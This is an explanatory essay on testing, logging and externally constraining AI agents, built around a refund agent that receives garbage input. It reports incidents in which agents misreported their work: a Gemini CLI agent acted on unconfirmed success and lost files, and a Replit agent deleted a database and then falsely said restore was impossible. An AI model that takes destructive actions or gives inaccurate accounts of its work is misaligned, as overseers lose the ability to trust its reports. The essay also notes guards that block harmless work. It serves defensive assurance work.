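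Correct data needs the most trials because it is the most common input. If the shop had 300 clean runs on correct data, the bound for that class would be 1 per cent, or up to 990 harmful runs per 100,000 requests, far more than all the garbage could cause. The shop needs about 30,000 clean runs to support the 0.01 per cent in the table.

The share of requests with each kind of bad input is often less certain than the harm rate. Public bug reports don't show how often tools fail in a particular shop, and an audit of the shop's own records has the same statistical limits as a test. If staff check 3,000 random orders and find no stale payment record, up to about 0.1 per cent of orders could still have one. The shares can also change suddenly. If a software update drops every decimal point, wrong prices go from 0.4 per cent of requests to all of them. With 1,000 requests a day and a harm rate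 of 1 per cent, expected overpayments rise from one every 25 days to ten a day.

Adding several bounds also weakens confidence in the total. If each of the four tested classes has a 5 per cent chance that its bound is too low, the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 20 per cent. To keep 95 per cent confidence in the sum, the shop could limit that chance to 1.25 per cent for each class, which raises the number of clean trials each class needs to support "below 1 per cent" from 299 to about 440.

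### A small failure rate over 50 steps

Long tasks give an agent more opportunities to fail. If each step fails independently with probability *p* and any failure spoils the task, the probability of a spoiled task is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *n* is now the number of steps. Over 50 steps, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent per step spoils 4.9 per cent of tasks, and a rate of 1 per cent spoils 39.5 per cent.

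An agent's steps are rarely independent. An agent that reads a wrong price at step 2 may repeat the mistake at steps 10 and 30, so failures may be concentrated in fewer tasks. With an average failure rate of 0.1 per cent per step, the share of tasks with at least one failure could be from 0.1 to 5 per cent. An agent may also correct an early mistake before it does any harm. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of separate components without evidence that the components fail independently, and they cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together.

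Testing steps separately doesn't save effort either. To keep spoiled tasks below 1 per cent over 50 steps, the failure rate per step has to be below about 1 in 5,000, and showing that takes about 14,900 clean steps. Running 299 complete tasks takes about as many steps and doesn't require the steps to be independent. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies statistical limits on whether an agent can complete a dangerous multi-step task, similarly cautions that such limits hold only under assumptions that audits don't test.

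### Why testing alone can't establish very low rates

Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper concerned aircraft software that must have no more than a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets this limit fails about once in 10 billion hours. Testing one copy would take over a million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. When Butler and Finelli extended the improvement curve of the program mentioned above, it reached the target only after 23 fixes, and finding the last of those bugs would take 340,000 years.

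Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what a person should believe after a clean test. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000. Similarly, someone who considered all failure rates equally likely and then sees 299 clean refunds should give even odds that the next 300 will include a failure. To expect a billion hours without failure, one must either observe about a billion failure-free hours or have strong reasons for confidence before the test.

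A refund agent doesn't need to meet aircraft standards, but it can run into the same problem. At 1,000 requests a day, an agent that does harm once in 100,000 requests has a 97 per cent chance of doing harm within a year. Showing even that rate takes about 300,000 clean trials. This is more feasible than it was in 1993, because a supplier can run many copies of an agent at once. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made very large tests possible. They added that the main doubt then concerns the test software and the oracle, since one mistake there can invalidate all 300,000 trials. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show.

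### Ways to need fewer trials

The most direct reply is to use earlier evidence. A supplier whose previous agents all met their targets deserves more trust than a newcomer, but not much more. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after *n* successes in *n* projects, someone with no prior opinion should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After nine successful agents, there is still a 9 per cent chance that the tenth falls short, even if all ten projects are similar. Earlier evidence can be stronger for simple software. Careful checking might justify confidence that a few lines of code limiting refunds contain no faults, but nobody can say the same of a language model.

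System design can also reduce the number of trials needed. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, propose designing systems so that their reliability doesn't depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance, which never credited safety-critical software with a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 and relied on separate safety mechanisms to reduce the risk further. If the refund agent accepts 1 per cent of wrong prices, a separate check misses 1 per cent of the resulting overpayments, and the two fail independently, then only 1 in 10,000 wrong prices leads to an undetected overpayment.

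It is hard to prove that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In Butler and Finelli's own example, three versions run once a second and vote on each result, and each version fails once in a million runs. The system's chance of failing within an hour is about 1 in 100 million if the versions fail independently, but it could be as high as 1 in 100 if they don't. Two language models that read the same wrong price are also unlikely to fail independently.

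If the possible harm is limited, failures don't have to be as rare. For example, a €50 refund limit cuts the largest possible loss on the phone case by a factor of 33, to €37.50. The shop could then accept 33 times as many errors for the same expected loss, and would need correspondingly fewer trials.

Fault injection, a form of accelerated testing, also reduces the number of trials needed. In normal use, the shop would have to process about 75,000 requests to see 299 wrong prices, but a tester can inject them in an afternoon. If none of these runs causes harm, the harm rate for wrong prices is below 1 per cent. Wrong prices appear in 0.4 per cent of requests, so they would cause fewer than 4 harmful runs per 100,000 requests. This bound is only as accurate as the estimate of that 0.4 per cent share, and it doesn't cover failures on correct data.

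### Estimating rare behaviour

Even when the input stays the same, a model may produce a bad action only rarely. *Importance sampling* estimates how often this happens by running an altered model that misbehaves more often. Suppose the original model makes a harmful tool call once in 100,000 runs, and the altered one makes the same call once in ten. The tester runs the altered model 1,000 times and sees about 100 harmful calls. Each counts as a ten-thousandth of a call, because the original model is 10,000 times less likely to make it. The estimate is 100 ÷ 10,000 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 100,000.

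*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used deliberately unsafe versions of models in this way and matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained the altered model to produce the event without any examples of it. They tested the method on over 300 events with known probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. For one group of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. With 128 samples per estimate, 95 per cent of estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability. That is impressive for such rare events but too imprecise for a contract. The larger of their two models had only 2.6 billion parameters, and the method requires access to the model's weights, which most businesses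 don't have.

The main danger is that the altered model may produce only one version of the failure. A commenter on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, which applies a related method to a small Qwen model, describes a model that can insult users with either of two words. If the altered model uses only the rarer word, the estimate will leave out most of the insults. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for not guaranteeing accuracy. Such an estimate can therefore show that a failure is more common than the supplier thought, but a low estimate is weak evidence of safety.

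Testers can also estimate the risk of rare failures by extrapolating from the riskiest inputs they have tried. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each test input was to produce a bad output, even if no bad output had appeared. They fitted a straight line to the ten highest probabilities on a suitable logarithmic scale, then extended it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of inputs. When they used 900 inputs to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. A tester of the refund agent could run each wrong price repeatedly, estimate how often it leads to an overpayment, and extend the line from the prices with the highest rates.

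The extrapolation assumes that real use will bring the same kinds of input as the test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show that forecasts can be far too low when the test lacks a rare but risky kind of input. On a set of toxic prompts from real users, the method underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models they tried. They could make the forecasts more accurate by retraining the models, but a shop that rents its model can seldom do that. If every test order is in euros, extrapolating from the results won't predict what the agent does with its first order in yen, whose prices normally have no decimals.

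## Logs and independent records of what happened

A shop needs reliable records both to calculate an agent's failure rate and to answer a customer who says a refund never arrived. In both cases, someone who didn't watch the run has to reconstruct it from records that may disagree.

### Four records of one refund

Suppose the agent correctly decides to refund €12.50 for order 4417 and calls the refund tool once. The payment system sends the money, but its reply gets lost. The harness waits ten seconds and sends the request again without telling the model. This time the reply "refunded" arrives.

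| Record | What it contains | For order 4417 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's account | What the agent tells the customer or staff | "Your refund of €12.50 is on its way" |
| The trace | Messages, tool calls and tool results as the model saw them | One refund call and one reply, "refunded" |
| The harness log | What the harness sent, received, retried or blocked | Two requests, one timeout, one reply |
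| The target's record | The environment state, here the transfers in the payment system | Two transfers of €12.50 |

Nothing in the first three records is false, yet the shop has paid €25. The harness log gives reason to suspect a double payment but can't confirm it, because the first request might have been lost before it reached the payment system. Only the payment system's record shows how much money moved. It doesn't show why the agent paid, so an investigator needs the other records too.

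The harness usually writes both the trace and its own log, and many teams treat them as one record. They differ whenever the harness does something the model doesn't see. In *Agent terminal*, a bug report on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user describes commands that ran normally but whose output never reached the agent. Another user's report, *AI sometimes thinks terminal commands didn't succeed when they did*, describes an agent that moved or renamed files, concluded that the commands had failed, and sometimes ran them again. Each report is one person's account, but anyone who reads only the conversation could easily miss either fault.

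### The Gemini CLI file loss

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, on a Windows computer. The original account is no longer online, as Vanlightly notes in *Remediation*, but the website frontpage has a copy of a Hacker News discussion that quotes much of it. Together with WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025), it gives this sequence:

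1. The user asked the agent to rename the current folder and move its files to "anuraag_xyz project".
2. The agent found that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in. It decided to create a new folder next to it and move the files there.
3. It ran the command to create the folder, then the commands to move the files, and treated them all as successful.
4. The user couldn't find the new folder and asked the agent to undo the changes.
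5. The agent couldn't find the folder either. It replied that the command to create it had "likely failed silently" and that the data was lost.

According to WinBuzzer, the agent never made a "read-after-write" check, which means looking at the disk to confirm that a change has happened. Listing the directory once after creating the folder could have stopped the run before it moved any files.

The usual explanation for the loss is that Windows renames a file instead of moving it when the destination doesn't exist. Each file would then have taken the same name and overwritten the one before. But the user wrote that analysis with the help of AI and admitted having "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows command works. One commenter objected that Windows refuses to move several files to a single file name, and another claimed that the command creates the missing folder. A third pointed out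 that overwriting should have left one file with the folder's name, and none appeared in the output.

The agent clearly acted on a success it hadn't confirmed, but it isn't clear where the files went. Even the failure of the folder command is something the agent partly inferred. One commenter suspected that the harness had blocked the command because the new folder lay outside the permitted area. A harness log could have confirmed this. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* links to what it calls a purported record of the full session. Such a record can show which commands the agent ran, but locating the files would also require a listing of the disk after each command.

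An agent's account can also overstate the damage. A few days earlier, an agent from the coding service Replit had deleted software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's production database. It told him that restoring the database was impossible because every version was gone. Lemkin tried the restore function anyway, and it worked, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data*.

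### What a log must contain

To support a claim about how an agent handled bad input, a log must record the input exactly as it arrived, the versions and settings in use, the result of every check, each action with its confirmed effect, and the message to the user. In a test, it must also record the injected fault. This log covers one run of the lost-decimal test, and its last column lists what nobody could conclude without each entry.

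| Entry | Logged value | What its absence would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Versions and settings | Release 3.2, dated model version, no refund limit | Which system the result applies to |
| Injection | Price in the order database changed from 12.50 to 1250 | Whether the wrong price was the planned fault or a real one |
| Input 1 | Order lookup returns 1250 | Whether the fault reached the agent |
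| Check | Price range for phone cases: ran, fired, warning sent to the agent | Whether the model noticed the price unaided |
| Input 2 | Payment lookup returns 12.50 | Whether the agent found the right amount or guessed it |
| Action | Refund of 12.50, action number 4417-R1, sent once | What the agent tried to do |
| Confirmed effect | Payment system, read separately: one transfer of €12.50 | Whether the money moved, and how often |
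| Message | "Your refund of €12.50 is on its way" | Whether the customer got a true account |

The log entry for the check needs three possible values: it ran and raised a warning, it ran and found nothing, or it didn't run. If the log records only warnings, a blank could mean that the price was fine or that the check had crashed.

Logging input "exactly as it arrived" means logging it before the harness changes it. If the harness converts "1250" to "€1,250.00" and logs the converted value, an investigator can no longer tell whether the order service lost the decimal point or the harness misread a price in cents.

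### Finding out whether an action happened

Confirmation that an action took effect is the hardest log entry to obtain when something fails between the action and the reply. If the refund agent gets no reply, it may pay the customer twice by retrying or not at all by giving up.

An operation is *idempotent* if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is idempotent, but sending €12.50 is not. A payment system can make refunds idempotent by requiring a unique key with each request and refusing to pay twice for the same key. *Reconciliation* means comparing one's own records with the target's after an interruption to establish what happened, such as whether the first payment went through.

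Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured the two separately. The November study used 24 constructed cases in which an agent adds an alert, creates or updates a ticket, or moves a case to its next stage. Two models each answered every case twice, and Xu stored the 96 responses and replayed them in every trial, so differences between trials couldn't come from the models. The target system kept its own record of every effect, separate from that of the runtime, the part of the harness that carries out actions. Xu then injected ten classes of fault.

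| Fault class | What it would mean for a refund |
|---|---|
| Invalid or outdated permission | The agent requests a payment after staff have withdrawn its right to pay |
| Crash after reserving the action | The runtime notes the planned refund, then stops |
| Crash before the effect | The runtime stops during the attempt, and no money moves |
| Lost or late response | The money moves, but the reply doesn't arrive in time |
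| Crash after the effect | The money moves, but the runtime stops before noting it |
| Failed evidence write | The runtime can't save its record of the reply |
| Failed completion write | The runtime can't mark the refund as finished |
| Pause, resume or stop | Someone interrupts the runtime midway |
| Replay | The same request arrives twice |
| Tampering | Someone alters the saved evidence |

Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux, including 4,000 on each without faults. The full runtime wrote each intended action in a ledger before attempting it, attached a key that the target honoured, and checked the target after a crash. Three simpler runtimes had no ledger, no protection against replays and no way to recover. The counts below were identical on both platforms.

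| Runtime | Repeated effects after a crash or replay | Crash-after-effect outcomes left ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 |
| Full, without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 |
| Each of the three simpler ones | 117 of 200 | 34 of 100 |

The paper's title comes from the result in the middle row. Without reconciliation, the runtime never repeated an action, but it also never determined whether the action had happened. A shop using that runtime wouldn't refund anyone twice, but staff would have to look up every interrupted refund.

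Removing the ledger and its related functions didn't cause actions to repeat, but in all 170 relevant trials the target contained an effect that the runtime had no final record of. The runtime recovered in 200 of 300 trials instead of all 300. One of the simpler runtimes kept an ordinary log on disk, which roughly halved its speed, but it repeated as many actions as the other two, since a log prevents a repeat only if something checks it before acting.

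Without an injection record, Xu couldn't verify that the fault had occurred in the 500 original trials per platform with lost or late responses, and so classed their results as unknown. A later supplement recorded each of these faults as it happened. In it, the simpler runtimes repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials and the full runtime in none. None of the repeats involved moving a case to its next stage, because the target first checked which stage the case was in. A payment system could similarly refuse any refund on an order already marked as refunded.

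### What the safeguards cost

The full runtime worked at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest one, completing 42 operations a second instead of 319 on Linux and 3 instead of 21 on Windows. It also stored about 10 kilobytes more per action. Neither difference matters much for a shop with 1,000 refunds a day, since 3 operations a second is about 259,000 a day and the extra storage is 10 megabytes a day. Both would matter more for an agent that edits thousands of records a minute.

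The more serious problem is that a broken log can stop the work. The full runtime did not mark an action as finished until it had saved the evidence. When Xu made that save fail, 75 of 100 trials on each platform ended unresolved. The runtime saves its evidence after acting, so the refund may already have gone through while the case stays open. The shop has to decide in advance whether it prefers open cases or cases closed without proof. For refunds, open cases seem better, provided someone works through them.

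These results are clear-cut partly because the setting was simple. Xu wrote both the runtimes and the target and ran everything on single machines. The 7,513 trials reused the same 24 cases, so they are far from independent. The two platforms replayed the same responses, so their agreement shows only that the software behaves consistently. The stored responses also leave out one likely failure. After a timeout, a live agent might request the refund again as a new action, and if the harness gives that action a new key, the payment system will pay twice. Deriving the key from the order number and the returned item would prevent this, as long as a customer can't legitimately receive two refunds for the same item.

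### Conclusions that outrun the record

A company can have plenty of logs and still be unable to answer a question about one decision. Solozobov (2026), in *DEMM-Bench*, calls the mistake of treating the presence of a log as proof that it is sufficient the "container fallacy". The benchmark tests for it with eight questions:

- Who performed the action?
- On whose authority?
- What exactly did the agent request, and what did it carry out?
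- Which rule applied?
- What information was the decision based on?
- Which data and systems did the agent touch?
- Which versions of the model, prompt and tools were in use?
- How well can anyone verify the answers?

Solozobov built 64 synthetic cases from eight kinds of record, such as audit trails, provenance graphs and signed delegation tokens. Each kind appeared once complete and seven times with a defect, such as a missing policy or conflicting identities. Solozobov then tested simple rules for deciding whether the records were sufficient. The rules "there is a trace" and "the record has a valid format" each wrongly accepted 48 of the 64 cases, and the rule "there is a ledger" wrongly accepted 32.

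The design made 56 of the 64 cases insufficient from the start, so these rates don't show how often companies overrate their logs. Two stricter rules, one of them a checklist of four kinds of document, accepted all eight complete cases and no others. That weakens the argument against checklists somewhat, though real records are unlikely to be as clearly complete or defective as these. Solozobov's own scorer, which examines each question separately, also accepted no insufficient case. But it classified only 56 per cent of the individual answers correctly, and only 25 per cent of those about what the agent had requested and carried out, which matter most in a disputed refund.

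The shop will probably find the questions more useful than the scores. Someone could pick ten past refunds at random and try to answer all eight questions for each using only the logs. If the logs don't show which version of the refund policy the agent read, the shop can't tell whether a wrong payment came from an outdated policy or from the agent misreading the current one.

### Logs that reveal changes

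A supplier whose agent has overpaid has a motive to alter the log. A tamper-evident log makes changes detectable, though it doesn't prevent them. The usual method is a hash chain, in which each log entry includes a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short value calculated from data, and it almost certainly changes if even one character of the data does. If someone changes 1250 to 12.50 in an old entry, the hash stored in the next entry no longer matches.

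Someone who can rewrite the whole log could recalculate every hash, so Xu's runtime also authenticated the entries with a secret key. It detected all 89 confirmed alterations and raised no false alarms in 1,000 clean trials. Without the key authentication, it detected none of the alterations. Xu notes that the method is not proven to protect against someone who holds the key or controls every copy.

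If the supplier holds the key, the shop still has to trust the supplier. The shop can reduce that dependence by requesting the latest hash every day and storing it. The stored hashes also help it detect deletions from the end of the log, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. A sealed log can still contain false entries. If the refund tool reported "refunded" but no money moved, the log preserves the false report, and the shop can correct it only by using the payment system's record.

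### Common formats and legal duties

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. Its conventions for generative AI define common names for the details of model calls, tool calls and agent runs. For example, the model that the software requested and the model that answered are recorded under separate names, which helps to detect an unannounced change of model version. Common names also let a buyer compare agents from different suppliers without writing a new program for each.

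OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out the content of prompts and tool results by default, because it can be sensitive and very large. A default installation may therefore record that an order lookup took 200 milliseconds and succeeded, but not that it returned 1250. The shop has to switch on content recording to capture that value. In 2025, the conventions were still labelled as under development and had no standard field for an effect confirmed at the target or for an injected fault, though a tester can add both as custom fields.

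Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risky situations and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Other articles require suppliers and users to keep these logs for at least six months. Like Article 15, Article 12 has been postponed and does not apply before December 2027.

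The article prescribes specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, so a supplier of any other system could plausibly comply with a log that omits the raw tool result or the confirmed effect. A legally adequate log may therefore not show what happened to order 4417. Solozobov also stresses that a good score on *DEMM-Bench* doesn't establish legal adequacy.

### Privacy and storage

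A complete log of refund conversations contains names, addresses, complaints and sometimes health information that a customer volunteered. European data protection law requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and keep it no longer than necessary. Replacing personal details with stand-ins helps, but careless redaction can destroy the evidence. If the software masks every number, the log can't show whether the agent received 1250 or 12.50. Redaction can also remove the garbage input itself when that input is a personal detail, such as an address cut off after the first line.

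The shop could keep exact copies for a few weeks with restricted access, and redacted copies for longer. Deleting a customer's data from a hash chain would break the chain, so the shop should store personal data elsewhere and put only its hash in the chain. The software should add a random value to the data before hashing it, or anyone could work out a short entry, such as a price or a postcode, by trying every possibility.

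A log's size depends on whether it stores repeated text. Each new prompt usually contains the whole conversation so far. If each of 50 steps adds 2 kilobytes, storing every prompt in full takes about 2,550 kilobytes, while storing only the additions takes 100. Storing only the additions is enough as long as the harness also records when it shortens or replaces the history.

Keeping only the runs that raised an error would discard most silent faults. It is better to keep every run that triggered a check or a complaint, plus a random sample of the rest, and to note which runs belong to the sample. The shop can then estimate failure rates from the sample without the complaints distorting them.

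### Recorded reasoning as evidence of cause

Many models write out reasoning before they act, but that reasoning may not be the cause of the action. After the Replit deletion, the agent attributed its behaviour to "panicking in response to empty queries". This is a useful lead, because investigators can check whether the queries really returned nothing. But the agent gave this explanation afterwards, when asked, and it had already described the restore function incorrectly.

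People who discussed the Gemini case disagreed about whether to ask an agent for its reasons. One argued that a model can at least read a long record faster than a person, and may notice which command failed. Another replied that the answer will sound plausible but have no relation to what happened. Both can be right if the shop uses the answer to find which part of the log to check, then reads that part itself.

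Reasoning written before an action is useful because the agent couldn't yet know the outcome, but the action can still differ from the reasoning. In *Incident Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, a Gemini CLI user describes tool calls that lacked required details, such as a file path, even though the recorded reasoning had identified those details correctly. Some providers also return only a summary of the reasoning, which may omit the relevant step.

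An experiment gives better evidence of cause. Suppose the refund agent pays €1,250, and its reasoning mentions that the order service described the price as "verified". A tester can restore the situation just before the decision and run the agent 50 times with that word in the tool result and 50 times without it. If the agent overpays in 40 runs with the word and 41 without it, the word is unlikely to have been the main cause, even if the reasoning suggests it was. If removing the word cuts the overpayments from 40 to 5, the supplier has found something worth fixing. The test needs the exact input and the same model version because replaying a log after a change of model or prompt can produce different results, as Solozobov notes.

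## What can be enforced or proved outside the model

Tests, logs and replays help predict what a model will do with bad input. Engineers can also limit what the model's output can cause. A model only produces text, so the shop loses no money until other software carries out a request in that text. If that software refuses every refund above the original charge, the agent can't refund €1,250 for a phone case, however it reacts to the wrong price.

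In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that developers should treat AI components as untrusted black boxes and check them from outside while they run. They call this "safe use of AI", as distinct from "safe AI". Pan and colleagues similarly recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority like an untrusted service account's.

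### Checks from input to action

Before the model reads a tool result, the harness can parse it strictly and reject it if it doesn't fit a schema, a written description of the expected fields and formats. This keeps half a web page or an empty price field from reaching the model. A schema that requires prices to be text with exactly two decimals would also reject "1250". But many services send prices as numbers, and in JSON, the usual data format, 1250 and 1250.00 are the same number, so a schema can't require the two decimals.

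Comparing sources can catch wrong values that are well formed. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, a 2020 collection of technical notes, gives the example of a monitor that compares the distance measured by a laser scanner with the distance from a stereo camera. The refund harness could compare the order price with the payment record and hold the case if they differ. A careful agent might do this anyway, but the harness does it every time and can block the payment. The check would also raise false alarms, because the two figures differ whenever a customer has used a voucher.

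Permissions determine which actions an agent can take. The shop could provide a refund tool without an amount field and let the payment system fill in the original charge. This would prevent the €1,250 refund, but also partial refunds. Tight permissions can greatly reduce the amount of ordinary work an agent completes. In one set of tests in *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), agents that could read records but not change them completed 12.5 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 53.1 per cent without the restriction.

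Rules can also check each action before it happens. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* shows a rule for a refund tool in Cedar, a language for writing permissions. The rule compares the requested amount with a constant, so it would allow a $499 refund on a $12.50 phone case. Refunds are supposed to be "limited to $500 or less", but the rule's condition is "less than 500", so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. Cedar evaluates each request separately and can't keep a running total, according to InfoQ (2026), so AWS has added Dogwood, an extension for rules about sequences of actions.

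For some actions, the software can ask a person to confirm. LeanGuard, the rule checker that Sankar and colleagues built, ties each confirmation to the exact action and accepts it only once, so a customer's agreement to €12.50 can't authorize €1,250. Too many such requests lead to "approval fatigue", as AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* calls it. The shop could also hold each refund for an hour so that it can be reversed, and cap total refunds at €2,000 a day. With that cap, a software update that corrupts every price can't cost more than €2,000 before the next day.

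A check sometimes can't run, for example because the payment record is unavailable. The software then either stops the action ("fails closed") or lets it through ("fails open"). Developers can choose the wrong one by accident. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) point out in *NOMOS* that the outcome can depend on how a rule is worded. "Refund only if the customer has confirmed" blocks the refund when the confirmation is missing from the data, but "Refuse if the order already has a refund" lets the payment through when the refund history is missing.

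Xu injected invalid or outdated permissions to compare fail-open and fail-closed runtimes. The fail-open runtime carried out the unauthorized action in all 100 trials, and the fail-closed ones in none. The simplest fail-closed runtime was no slower than the fail-open one. But failing closed also stops legitimate work. Of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard blocked in its customer-service tests, 72 were blocked because the software that gathers facts for the checker had failed, not because the checker had established that they broke a rule.

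### A limit on refunds

For any order, let *C* be the amount the customer originally paid, *R* the total that the shop has already refunded, and *a* the amount the agent now requests. The payment service pays only if

*a* > 0 and *R* + *a* ≤ *C*

We need to prove that *R* ≤ *C* for every order at all times. Before any refund, *R* is 0, which can't exceed *C*. A refund of *a* raises the total to *R* + *a*, and the service pays it only if the new total is at most *C*. So no sequence of requests can push *R* above *C*. The proof doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so it holds for any model, prompt or input.

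For order 4417, *C* is €12.50. The service refuses if the agent requests €1,250, and pays only once if the agent requests €12.50 a hundred times. Both protections depend on three assumptions.

| Assumption | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| Every payment passes through the check | Staff pay some refunds through a different system |
| The charge record is correct and in the same unit as the request | The record holds 1250 cents, and the check compares this with a request for 1250 euros |
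| The service counts all refunds already paid | Two requests arrive together, and the service sees a total of zero for both |

The last failure is common in software that handles several requests at once. The system acts on a permission after the facts behind it have changed, which Peng and Wu (2026) call stale authorization in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*. In their test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. Systems that checked the budget first and paid afterwards let about 80 through. Their own system, MasuGate, blocks other changes to the budget between the check and the payment, and it let exactly 50 through.

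MasuGate locks only the affected budget, so unrelated work can continue. When each operation took an extra 10 milliseconds, it handled 86 operations a second, compared with 53 for a single lock on the whole system. Human approval makes the problem harder because the facts have more time to change. In one test, MasuGate rechecked the budget after each approval, and every approved transfer failed because a competing one had already used the money. Reserving the money in advance solved this. But an outside payment provider usually can't join a transaction in the shop's database, so the shop would have to reserve the amount, pay, and then reconcile the records.

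If the three assumptions hold, the shop never refunds more than it charged for an order. It can still refund the wrong order or a customer who isn't entitled to a refund. The agent can also tell the customer that €1,250 is on its way after the service has refused to pay it. On the outcome scale, the refusal only moves that run from a harmful effect to a silent wrong result.

### When the check reads the same bad record

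Suppose a developer takes *C* from the order service because the price is already there. After the faulty update, *C* is 1250. The agent requests €1,250, the check passes because 0 + 1250 ≤ 1250, and the shop loses €1,237.50. The proof is still valid because the refunds don't exceed the recorded charge, but it can't show that the recorded charge is wrong.

Such sharing can be hard to see. The payment record might be a nightly copy of the order database, or both might use the same faulty code to convert prices. The worst design would let the agent supply the original charge in its request. AWS similarly distinguishes facts from a user's login token, which the model can't alter, from values the model writes into a tool call.

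NOMOS, a system that turns written policies into rules, takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's own claims. This defends well against an agent that invents a confirmation, but less well against garbage input, because if a tool result is wrong, both the agent and the check rely on it. LeanGuard reads the underlying database directly, which helps if the fault is in the tool but not if it is in the database. For the refund limit, the safest source is probably the payment provider's record of the original charge.

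### Results from three enforcement systems

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a language in which each rule consists of an event, a condition and a response. For example, before a bank transfer, the software asks the user to confirm if the recipient isn't a family member. Other responses are to stop, take a fixed action, or have the model reconsider. The table compares AgentSpec with the two systems from 2026.

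| | AgentSpec | LeanGuard | NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on | Agents for coding, robots and driving | Customer service, five Qwen models | Airline and retail customer service, mainly one 26-billion-parameter model |
| Effect | Robot agent completed up to 79% of hazardous tasks in a category without rules, none with them | At least 33 forbidden calls without the guard, none with it | Share of data-changing calls that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% (airline) and from 30.8% to 6.9% (retail) |
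| Unnecessary blocks | 58 of 333 flagged programs were harmless | 164 of 1,702 blocked calls broke only rules stricter than the written policy | One trial rule blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 58.6% before, 54.3% after (robot) | 72.7% before, 70.9% after | About the same or better |

The checks are fast. AgentSpec took 1 to 3 milliseconds to evaluate a rule's conditions, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds, and NOMOS took microseconds. The larger drawback is that the agent completes less work, though explaining refusals helps. When LeanGuard refused a call without giving a reason, task success fell to 68.9 per cent, a statistically significant drop. The drop was not statistically significant when LeanGuard named the broken rule and added a hint.

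The two zeros in the table show only that rules can stop hazards someone has foreseen, because the AgentSpec researchers wrote their rules by hand from detailed descriptions of the risks in the test set. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules instead, they caught 87 per cent of risky programs, but one of its rules for the robot banned all pouring, including watering a plant.

LeanGuard let through no forbidden calls by design, because the rules that blocked calls also defined which calls counted as forbidden. A model judge that compared the runs with the full written policy flagged 6.5 per cent of them with the guard and 9.7 per cent without it. Some of those flags were the judge's mistakes, and others concerned requirements that the rules left out. Yu and colleagues scored NOMOS against a separate set of reference rules, so its remaining violations are better evidence of what such systems miss.

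### What a proof can cover

The most practical proofs are about a small checker. Sankar and colleagues wrote theirs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. They proved that whenever the checker allows a call, the call satisfies the rules and no part of the evaluation has failed. The computer verifies the proof once, when developers build the policy, not for each call. AWS has also used Lean to prove its policy language correct, according to Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language*. These proofs are possible because the checker is ordinary software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends keeping AI out of such guards, because they need more assurance than the component they monitor and AI could make their behaviour unverifiable.

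A proof about a workflow covers the order and interaction of several steps. Peng and Wu proved that, under MasuGate, simultaneous requests always produce a result the system could have reached by handling them one at a time and checking each against the facts at that moment. Their proof assumes that nobody changes the budget by another route, such as an administrator's script. LeanGuard's rules can require one step before another, such as looking up an order before changing it. A proof can then establish that the lookup happened, but not that the model understood the result.

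*Certified robustness* is a proof about the neural network itself. For an image classifier *f* and a picture *x*, it might state that

*f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) whenever the distance between *x* and *x′* is at most ε

This guarantees, for instance, that slight changes in brightness won't make the classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit.

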